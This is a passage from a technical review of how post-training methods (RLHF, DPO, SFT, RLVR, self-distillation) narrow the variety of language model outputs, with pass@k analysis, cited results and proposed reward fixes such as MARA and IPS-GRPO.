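The OpenAI comparisons could not separate the effects of the training stages because the company had released few details. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF directly. As Karouzos and colleagues report, RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts. The second measure would detect a model that ends every story with a wedding, even if it wrote each wedding differently. The comparison isolates the effect of adding RLHF to a fine-tuned model, but it doesn't show whether the reward or the updates are responsible.

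*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) similarly reports that both SFT and reinforcement learning reduced the variety of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers, but reinforcement learning reduced it much more. The SFT examples came from outside the model, so they could introduce solutions it rarely produced. Reinforcement learning mostly reinforced solutions the model already had.

Karouzos and colleagues found a different result in Olmo 3, an open model family with a checkpoint released after every training stage. They studied 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, sampling 16 outputs per prompt. The Think models were trained on long reasoning traces written by two other models. The Instruct models started from the first Think checkpoint and were trained on data from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight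 from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in average distance in meaning between outputs, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning. The first Instruct checkpoint was trained from a Think checkpoint and regained a median of 40% of the variety that checkpoint had lost, so further supervised training can reverse part of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data determines where the loss occurs. That is plausible, but the Think and Instruct data differ in format, content and number of sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

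The table is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning from human preferences is harmless to variety, because the reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards. Preferences entered mainly through DPO, which removed 23% of the base model's variety in the Instruct models. DPO does not sample from the policy during training, so this loss comes from the preference data and the objective rather than from feedback through on-policy updates. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety in the Instruct models.

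The RL-Zero variants may have kept their variety partly because training had changed them so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. The supervised stage may also have passed on an earlier loss of variety, since the two models that wrote the Think examples, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had gone through reinforcement learning themselves.

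### Removing bad answers and losing good ones

A base model's outputs differ partly because many of them are wrong. To separate these differences from useful variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance in meaning among all 16 outputs and then among only the correct ones. If training had only removed mistakes, the distance among correct outputs would have stayed the same.

The results depended on the task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things such as format, 83% of the loss remained among the correct outputs. On mathematics the share was between 57% and 64%. On two programming tests it was 38% and less than 10%, so most of the variety that disappeared there had come from faulty programs. (A comparison of program structure suggested that correct programs had become more alike than these figures imply.)

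The absolute loss of variety among correct answers can be small even when the share is large. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers already had little variety, equivalent to about 1.7 completely different texts, compared with between 1.3 and 1.6 for the finished models. The comparison uses only problems with at least two correct outputs, so easy problems make up a larger proportion of the base model's set than of the finished models' sets.

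No checker can sort good stories from bad ones. On creative-writing prompts, the base model's outputs were as varied as 6.9 completely different texts, while the finished Think and Instruct models' outputs were as varied as about 2.6. A language model judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety was therefore probably bad writing, but comparing two stories at a time doesn't measure how many good kinds of story were also lost. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety on these prompts and won about half of its comparisons, which is expected because its training never rewarded good stories.

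### Raters who prefer typical text

Even careful raters may favour familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) attributes mode collapse to this typicality bias and proposes a prompting method to recover some of the variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer answers with a higher probability under a base model, even among answers matched for correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also attributes the collapse partly to the data.

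The tilted distribution shows why a small bias could matter. Suppose the reward is an output's true quality q plus α times the logarithm of its reference probability:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \rho(y|x).$$

The optimum under a KL penalty is then proportional to

$$\rho(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Without the bias, two equally good jokes keep their reference odds, whatever β is. With α = 0.1, a joke ten times as likely as another gets 0.23 more reward. At β = 0.1 the exponent on ρ is 2, so reference odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. At β = 0.02 the exponent is 6, and the odds become 729 to 1. This can happen even when the reward model and the optimiser both work perfectly, because the reward model has learned what raters prefer.

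On this account, the cause is in the raters' data, and the lost outputs are good ones, since the compared answers were equally correct. But equally correct answers can differ in quality. Raters may prefer a typical answer because it is easier to follow, in which case some of the effect reflects a real preference that developers might want to keep. If they prefer it only because it is familiar, a user who asks for twenty story ideas loses variety for no good reason.

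### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured variety in finished models. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users and had 25 models each answer 100 of these questions 50 times. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings are identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's own answers to a question was above 0.8.

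Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or text generated by other models as possible causes. Gwern's page *Generative AI mode collapse* similarly argues that even models without RLHF can end up imitating ChatGPT's narrow style because so much text now comes from ChatGPT.

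Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question how much of this similarity is a loss of ideas. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with those for answers to unrelated questions, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and found that between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison suggests. The revised text of *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

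They also re-examined the paper's main example, its claim that models compare time to either a river or a weaver. In new samples from 15 models, 80.5% of the answers included a river. A sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%) both appeared more often than a weaver (13.6%), and a long tail of rarer comparisons included a glacier and a candle. One image was still extremely common, though the answers did not form two clusters. Nobody in either study asked people the same questions, so we don't know how often human writers would choose the river.

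Neither study isolates a cause, because both looked mainly at finished models. A second part of *Artificial Hivemind* is more informative about rewards. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when answers were of similar overall quality and raters disagreed about them. A fixed score does the most to favour one acceptable answer over another in these cases.

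### The same one-sided signal under three methods

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether the training method matters by varying it while keeping the preference fixed. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with two options expressing opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, giving 12 runs per model and method. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

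All three methods made the trained side dominant, even on topics absent from training. With SFT, the models chose it on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The preference also appeared when they answered in their own words. For the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues calculated the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly from the probabilities of the two options, so random sampling of answers can't explain the result. The experiment isolates the effect of a one-sided training signal and shows that it can make a model one-sided without reinforcement learning.

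The default answers became one-sided, as expected, because the models were trained to give such answers. It is more worrying that the models also became worse at giving the other side when a prompt explicitly requested it, although they could do so easily before training. More training steps and a weaker KL penalty both made this worse. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which option matched the requested view. In a minority, it identified the option correctly but still chose the other one.

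Gwern had described a similar difference between two OpenAI models. Both wrote mediocre poems by default, but a prompt could move text-davinci-002 to another style much more easily than text-davinci-003. A user who always gets the same kind of poem can ask for another, provided the model can still write it. Dierking and colleagues found that training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability but left most of the default preference in place, so a model can have a narrow default without losing range.

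### Self-distillation narrows without ranking correct answers

Self-distillation is a newer method that replaces the single reward for an output with feedback on every token. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a version in which the model attempts a problem several times and a checker identifies the correct attempts. A second copy of the model, the teacher, receives one correct attempt as an example. The original model, the student, learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own attempts.

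The checker gives all correct attempts the same verdict, but the teacher gives more probability to text that resembles the example. Suppose a model uses strategy A 75% of the time and strategy B 25% of the time, and both always succeed. Then 75% of the examples use A and 25% use B. After an example of A, the teacher uses A 90% of the time, and after an example of B, it uses B 70% of the time. Averaged over the examples, the teacher still uses A 75% of the time.

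With no extra KL penalty, the student best matches all these teachers by adopting their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1, which uses A about 81% of the time instead of the original 75%. If the developer then updates the teacher and draws new examples from the student, A's share grows again. A 0-or-1 reward with a KL penalty would have kept A at 75% at the optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive the general formula and show that the gap between two correct outputs widens whenever the examples give more support to the more likely one. The objective itself therefore favours a narrower policy, apart from any narrowing the updates cause.

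They tested this on multiple-choice science questions, with three random seeds per method:

| Model and method | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation scored higher than GRPO on one attempt but lower over sixteen. Its token entropy was also higher, which would wrongly suggest that it did better over sixteen attempts. But multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether good answers have disappeared. With four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time, so a model that stops guessing can score lower over sixteen attempts without losing any knowledge.

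A second task avoids most of this problem. Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a graph in which several routes led to the target, some shorter than others. Models trained with GRPO used relatively few kinds of route, and self-distilled models used even fewer. On harder graphs, where the usual routes were often blocked, the self-distilled models failed almost completely. Nicolicioiu and colleagues then replaced the model's own examples with correct ones from other models, chosen to cover more kinds of route. The models trained on these examples still used few kinds of route, however varied the examples were.

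## Does training on checkable answers narrow the solutions a model finds?

An answer checker is the cleanest test of a deterministic reward because it compares a final answer with the known solution and is nearly always right. When a policy trained on a sentiment classifier writes badly, the classifier's mistakes may be the cause. If training with an answer checker still makes a model worse in some way, the cause must be the objective, the updates or the limits of the model itself.

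### Counting solved problems with pass@k

Most studies measure that cost with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. For a problem that the policy solves with probability p on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems. An erratic model that solves every problem 30% of the time scores 30% at k = 1 and about 97% at k = 10. A rigid model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at both. The rigid model is better for someone who asks once, but the erratic one is already ahead at k = 2, with 51%. (In practice, researchers draw more than k outputs and calculate what share of all possible selections of k contain a correct one. If two of ten outputs are correct, pass@5 is 78%.)

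The average reward in RLVR is pass@1, so training directly improves only that end of the curve. Pass@k at large k depends on small success probabilities that hardly affect the reward. If the success rate on a hard problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, the average reward on that problem drops by only 0.009, but pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%.

Pass@k measures how many problems a model solves within k attempts, regardless of how varied its solutions are. A policy that has memorised one correct solution to each problem scores 100% at every k, and a policy that drifts toward writing all its solutions in one language, as Kulkarni and colleagues observed, needn't score any lower. Pass@k falls on a problem only if probability moves from correct outputs to wrong ones, which also lowers the expected reward. Such a shift can't be optimal for a policy that is free to adapt to each problem separately. The filtered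 model, for instance, would score 100% at every k.

Narrowing can be optimal for a policy that has to treat different problems alike. Suppose algebra solves 90% of the problems in a training set, a diagram solves the other 10%, and the policy can't tell in advance which approach a problem needs. If it uses algebra 70% of the time and a diagram 30% of the time, it scores 66% at k = 1 and 99.7% at k = 10. Its expected reward is linear in how often it uses each approach, so the best such policy always uses algebra and scores 90% at every k. Maximizing expected reward therefore removes an approach that some problems require, even when the checker makes no mistakes.

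### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after RLVR. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they ran similar tests on programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of six mathematics benchmarks, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

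They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and followed its scores on 2,000 training problems and 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
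| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 150, the model had achieved more than four fifths of its eventual single-attempt gain on new problems, but less than a sixth of its eventual loss at k = 256 had occurred. Most of the later improvement was limited to the training problems. Stopping at step 150 would have avoided most of the loss in this run.

The trained models solved few problems that their base models could not. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7B base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't give it new ways to reason. Distillation,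 which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, produced a model that solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested.

The sampling settings could account for some of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens once the others add up to 95%. If the software applies the temperature first, and the model is choosing between two tokens, the rarer one can still be sampled at 80/20 but never at 90/10. A modest increase in confidence can therefore make a solution seem to disappear. Yue and colleagues partly tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so neither the settings nor low token entropy explains the whole loss.

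Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Theory gives no reason to expect this drop, because the policy that maximises the penalised objective raises the success rate on every problem. This is only one comparison at one very small weight, but it suggests that a penalty may not protect coverage in practice.

### Does longer training find new solutions?

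ProRL, a 2025 training recipe, was a direct reply to such pessimism about RLVR. It runs GRPO for many more steps, with a KL penalty, periodic resets of the reference model and other measures against entropy collapse. Its developers argue that base models match RLVR-trained models only in fields where pretraining has already made them strong, and that RLVR can add substantial ability elsewhere.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, checked the resulting models question by question, counting a question as solved if at least one attempt passed. They allowed each model in the table at least 1,024 attempts per question, except OLMo, which had 256.

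| Trained model | Solved before and after training | Solved only after | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more solvable questions than it gained. The raw counts make ProRL look worse than it was, though, because its starting model had already solved 2,563 questions, leaving only 841 unsolved. After training, the model could no longer solve 7% of the questions it could solve before, but it could solve 6% of those it previously couldn't. The unsolved questions were presumably harder, so a 6% gain is not trivial.

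Chance also moves questions between the columns. If a model solves a question once in 1,024 attempts on average, a batch of 1,024 attempts has a 63% chance of including a success. With two batches from the same model, nearly half the time one would include a success and the other wouldn't. This noise adds to gains and losses equally, so it can't explain why ProRL lost nearly four times as many questions as it gained, but it makes the smaller differences in the table less certain.

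Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, single-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the trained model 30%. On three other tasks, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. Longer training therefore helped the model reach some new solutions but made it lose others.

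Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways. At 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, whereas DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reduced it on four and increased it on two. On Minerva, DAPO scored 41% with one attempt and 55% with 256, compared with 36% and 67% for supervised fine-tuning. Training on this dataset therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, although supervised fine-tuning has the advantage of examples from outside the model.

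### Do many attempts reward lucky guesses?

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound, and the problem gets worse as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would score 64% at k = 1,024 and over 99.9% at k = 8,192. A base model whose guesses vary more will hit the right answer by chance more often, so it could outscore a trained model without a single valid solution. When Wu and colleagues gave both models 8,192 attempts at AIME 2024, the starting model scored 93.3% and an earlier ProRL model 83.3%. The difference is three problems, and random guessing would beat both scores, so this comparison is weak evidence about reasoning.

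Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 hardest solved problems had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the figures were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model, leaving out one unclear case. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing therefore can't be the main reason the curves cross, though it could distort individual results at very large k. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) recommends checking a random sample of successes for valid reasoning and reporting how many lack it.

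### Can training combine old skills in new ways?

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to know what a base model could already do, so several groups have designed tasks that leave a particular combination of skills out of training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every training puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C or a longer solution built on it. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely did so on puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to produce the missing form.

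*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared reinforcement learning from two starting points. When the model had learned only the component skills, reinforcement learning gave it a lead that lasted up to k = 512 samples. When supervised training had already covered the combined task, the model without reinforcement learning caught up by k = 32. Reinforcement learning produced solutions that repeated sampling didn't find in the first case, and mainly made known solutions more frequent in the second.

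Other experiments found no such gain. In *Select and Improve* (2026), each problem is a chain of calculations, each using the previous result. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five steps when the supervised examples included two-step chains. It brought no improvement when the examples included only the separate calculations, although the model could do each one. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a gain of nearly 70 points on a familiar type of geometry problem that the base model solved 13% of the time, but none on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

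Qu offers a way to reconcile these results. A model may be able to carry out every step of a solution but almost never combine them, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce complete solutions that the model samples. If a correct solution turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a run with eight samples per prompt will produce one about every 1,250 prompts. If it turns up once in a billion, the run will probably never produce one to reward. In experiments on three small language models, checkpoints that reliably performed every step sometimes failed to improve because complete solutions never appeared in training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning effective.

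Easier problems can serve the same purpose. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a graph-search task on which the base model never earned a reward. When the researchers mixed in smaller graphs, the model learned to solve those first and then began to solve the large ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training can extend what a model solves only if some outside structure first makes the reward informative.

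The claim that RLVR can never take a model beyond its base is too strong, but the narrower claim, that ordinary RLVR tends to lose the ability to solve some problems the base model solves occasionally, has held up well. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to exactly these problems, since there is little to lose on problems the base model never solves. The starting point also matters. Qu cites 2026 work by Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models and improved pass@k at both small and large k, whereas supervised training followed by reinforcement learning mostly sharpened what the model could already do. It is less clear how any of this applies to the largest models, because the models that Yue, Wu and their colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters.

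### Correct and wrong solutions separately

Yu and colleagues measured variety among correct solutions alone by grouping the valid ones by strategy and calculating the effective number of strategies before and after training. All six training methods reduced this number, but none brought it close to one. The 3B models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of it, and the 7B models kept between 85.9% and 96.2%. At 90% retention, four equally common strategies become the equivalent of 3.6. The 7B model trained with GRPO kept 89.6%, while its share of wrong answers on MATH500 fell from 64% to 28%.

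Methods that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64. GTPO, which kept the fewest at both sizes, scored 85.6% and 89.6%, compared with 92.8% and 94.8% for the untrained models. But at 3B, four of the six methods scored slightly above the untrained model despite having lost some strategies, so a small loss of variety among correct solutions doesn't have to make any problem unsolvable.

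Hard problems produce both more errors and more uncertainty, but this doesn't fully explain why wrong outputs have higher token entropy. When Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problems, the wrong ones had higher entropy in all 12 models they plotted, and the difference was clear in ten. But token entropy doesn't measure how many different mistakes the models made. The exact retention figures are also uncertain, because they come from single runs and depend on a language model's judgement of whether the steps were valid.

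The number of different mistakes a model makes affects whether users can catch them by sampling again. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over twenty wrong answers, each appears 3.5% of the time, and a vote among many samples picks the correct answer. If the errors all give the same wrong answer, the vote picks that answer, and a user who asks again will usually get it again. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models had less entropy over final answers even though their token entropy had increased. On problems with one correct answer, some of that fall comes from better accuracy. But if the remaining errors also become more alike, agreement between samples stops being a useful sign that an answer is right.

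### No reward for doubt

A 1-or-0 reward also does not reward a model for stating how confident it is. An answer earns the same reward whether the model gives its confidence as 55% or 100%. Admitting ignorance earns less than guessing, because "I don't know" earns 0, while a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average.

Damani and colleagues proposed a reward in 2025 that changes this. Their method, RLCR, asks the model to state its confidence c and subtracts the squared error of that statement from the usual reward. With t = 1 for a correct answer and t = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

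$$t-(c-t)^2.$$

As with the squared-error reward discussed earlier, the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, the highest average reward is p², so choosing answers that are more likely to be right still increases the reward.

Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with plain GRPO and with their own method, DCPO, which rewards reasoning and confidence separately. The table gives Qwen3-8B's averages over five mathematics tests, using the model's stated confidence. Overconfidence is the average gap between confidence and accuracy where confidence is higher than accuracy.

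| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

Both error measures fell under GRPO here because accuracy rose more than stated confidence did, although Ma and colleagues describe RLVR as making calibration worse. However, the model's confidence became less useful for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Before training, a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one 61% of the time, counting ties as half. This fell to 53% after GRPO, barely better than chance, but was 75% with RLCR.

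The rise in overconfidence described earlier was measured from token probabilities, not stated confidence. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in an output, but their average of 0.98 after training would be extraordinarily high for a product over hundreds of tokens. It looks more like an average per token, which would measure how predictable the wording is and be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

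RLCR was slightly more accurate than GRPO on MATH-500 (90.2% to 88.0%) but clearly less accurate on the harder AIME 2024 (32.8% to 40.0%). The p² formula may explain this. Raising the success rate from 10% to 11% increases the plain reward by 0.01 but the best RLCR reward by only 0.002, so RLCR gives less reward for progress on hard problems. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which may weaken this effect.

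Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If a model is overconfident but its more confident answers are right more often, an update that makes correct answers more likely also tends to raise average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. DCPO avoids some of this conflict by using separate rewards. Its confidence reward depends on how far the model's confidence is from a target that combines the answer's correctness with the share of correct answers in its group.

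The group's share matters in theory because DCPO uses the absolute error, not the squared error. If the target were only the answer's own correctness, a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose 0.20 on average by stating 100% confidence but 0.32 by stating 80%, so it would be rewarded for overstating its confidence. In practice, removing the group's share raised calibration error only from 0.128 to 0.138 and lowered accuracy by about two points. Keeping both targets without separating the two rewards raised calibration error to 0.258 and lowered accuracy to 57.3%. Separate rewards therefore seem to account for most of the benefit. But they add no incentive to keep rare solutions, so a model that has lost one may learn to report low confidence on that problem without relearning how to solve it.

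## Which changes to the reward or the objective keep outputs varied?

If a reward scores each output separately, a policy can stop producing a rare solution without losing reward, as long as a common one scores as well. Developers can counter this by raising the scores of rare outputs, comparing each output with the other samples, or training toward a distribution that is already varied. They can also weaken the updates that make the policy more predictable, or leave training unchanged and ask for variety when they use the model.

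### Paying more for rare good outputs

MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation), which GX-Chen and colleagues derived from their analysis of the KL penalty, still gives each output its own score. The developer chooses a threshold above which an output counts as good. In each batch, the good output that is most likely under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every good output y then receives

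$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(y)},$$

and outputs below the threshold keep their original reward.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then normalizes. For good outputs, MARA's reward cancels the reference probability, so they are all equally likely. In Dymetman's problem with five outputs, the three correct ones have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. At β = 0.1, their rewards become 1.079, 1 and 1.020, and the optimal policy gives each of them a third of the probability. MARA also removes small reward gaps between good outputs. With a threshold of 0.7, two jokes with rewards of 0.81 and 0.80 would be equally likely.

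GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on the task of writing either 1 or 2, where nearly every run with an ordinary KL penalty had settled on a single number. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split, and they learned the required format as well as the earlier runs had. In a harder test with open-ended creative questions, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on a reward model's scores and set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch. They then scored the answers to new questions with a different reward model. RLOO in the table is a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other samples.

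| Training | Score from the second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the scores and the variety of wording, but its outputs still varied less in meaning than the untrained model's. The count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward KL version's lead is large enough to be meaningful.

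One likely reason for the weak effect on meaning is that MARA evens out the probabilities of texts, not ideas. If one plot has a thousand good wordings and another has one, the optimum gives the first plot a thousand times the probability. For outputs above the threshold, MARA also cancels the reference model's preference for natural text, so gibberish that the reward model scored above the threshold would be as likely at the optimum as a fluent answer. The higher scores from the second reward model suggest that this hadn't happened by the end of training, but training for a long time with a flawed classifier would be risky.

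### Dividing the reward by how often the outcome occurs

IPS-GRPO, the remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides each reward by the share of samples in the group that reached the same outcome. An outcome is whatever the developer counts as one result, such as a molecule or a final answer, regardless of how the policy reached it.

Suppose all eight samples for a prompt are correct, and six reach outcome A while two reach outcome B. Ordinary GRPO makes no change because the rewards tie. IPS-GRPO calculates these values:

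| Outcome | Share of group | Reward divided by share | Minus the group average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (six samples) | 0.75 | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.58 |
| B (two samples) | 0.25 | 4.00 | +2.00 | +1.73 |

The update therefore favours B. If the split were four to four, the scaled rewards would be equal and the policy would not change.

With exact probabilities and one logit per outcome, the logit of outcome i changes at the rate

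$$r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k,$$

which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This cancels the advantage that the log-odds rule gives to outcomes that are already likely. The same expression is the gradient of Σ rᵢ log pᵢ, so the method in effect replaces the expected reward with an objective that has diminishing returns. The objective that gave two groups of raters their favourite answer 60% and 40% of the time had this form too.

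Giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward works well when rewards are 0 or 1, because wrong outcomes get nothing and correct ones share equally. It works less well with graded scores. For the three jokes with rewards of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.30, the bad joke would get 16% of the probability. With 999 more equally bad jokes, the two good ones together would get about 0.5%. Adding the same constant to every reward also changes the probabilities, although it leaves the ordinary objective's best policy unchanged.

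Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid answers, such as finding all the causal graphs that fit a few observations. They trained Gemma-3 4B and measured the recovery rate, the share of valid answers that appeared in the model's samples. FlowRL, an earlier method, also trains a model toward a distribution defined by the rewards.

| Puzzle | IPS-GRPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
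|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 43.9% | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| 3D structures | 90.0% | 31.6% | 26.9% |
| Logical expressions | 60.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |

These differences are large and are averaged over five random seeds. But the recovery rate counts only distinct valid answers, so we can't tell from it whether IPS-GRPO also produced more invalid ones. Sinha and colleagues give no separate accuracy figures for these tasks.

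The result on causal graphs also depends on the settings. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO recovered 17.6%, barely more than GRPO's 16.0% in the main comparison. With groups of 16, it recovered between 33.1% and 43.9%, depending on the value of a floor that stops very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards. With groups of 32, the range fell to between 25.6% and 35.3%. The 43.9% in the table is the best result from the 15 combinations of settings tested.

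Results on an artificial grid task are similarly mixed. Several regions of the grid earn a high reward, and the target is to end in each cell with a probability proportional to its reward. In two dimensions, the distance from this target was 0.028 with GRPO and 0.003 with IPS-GRPO, a reduction of nearly 90%. In four dimensions, the distance fell from 0.00052 to 0.00037, a reduction of only 29%. The four-dimensional distances are small for all methods, probably because the measure averages over many more cells, so they don't indicate near-perfect matches. Sinha and colleagues don't report how much the distances varied between runs.

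This method depends on a useful definition of an outcome. If every sampled story counts as its own outcome, each has a share of one eighth in a group of eight, and dividing rewards by that share changes nothing. On a mathematics problem with one correct answer, counting final answers as outcomes scales all correct rewards by the same factor, which GRPO's standard deviation then removes. To preserve different solution strategies, a developer would need a program or model that recognises them. Sinha, Elango and Liu, in *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL*, a conference presentation of the same work, add that the method can't be used with PPO, which relies on a second network's predictions.

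### Setting a target mixture

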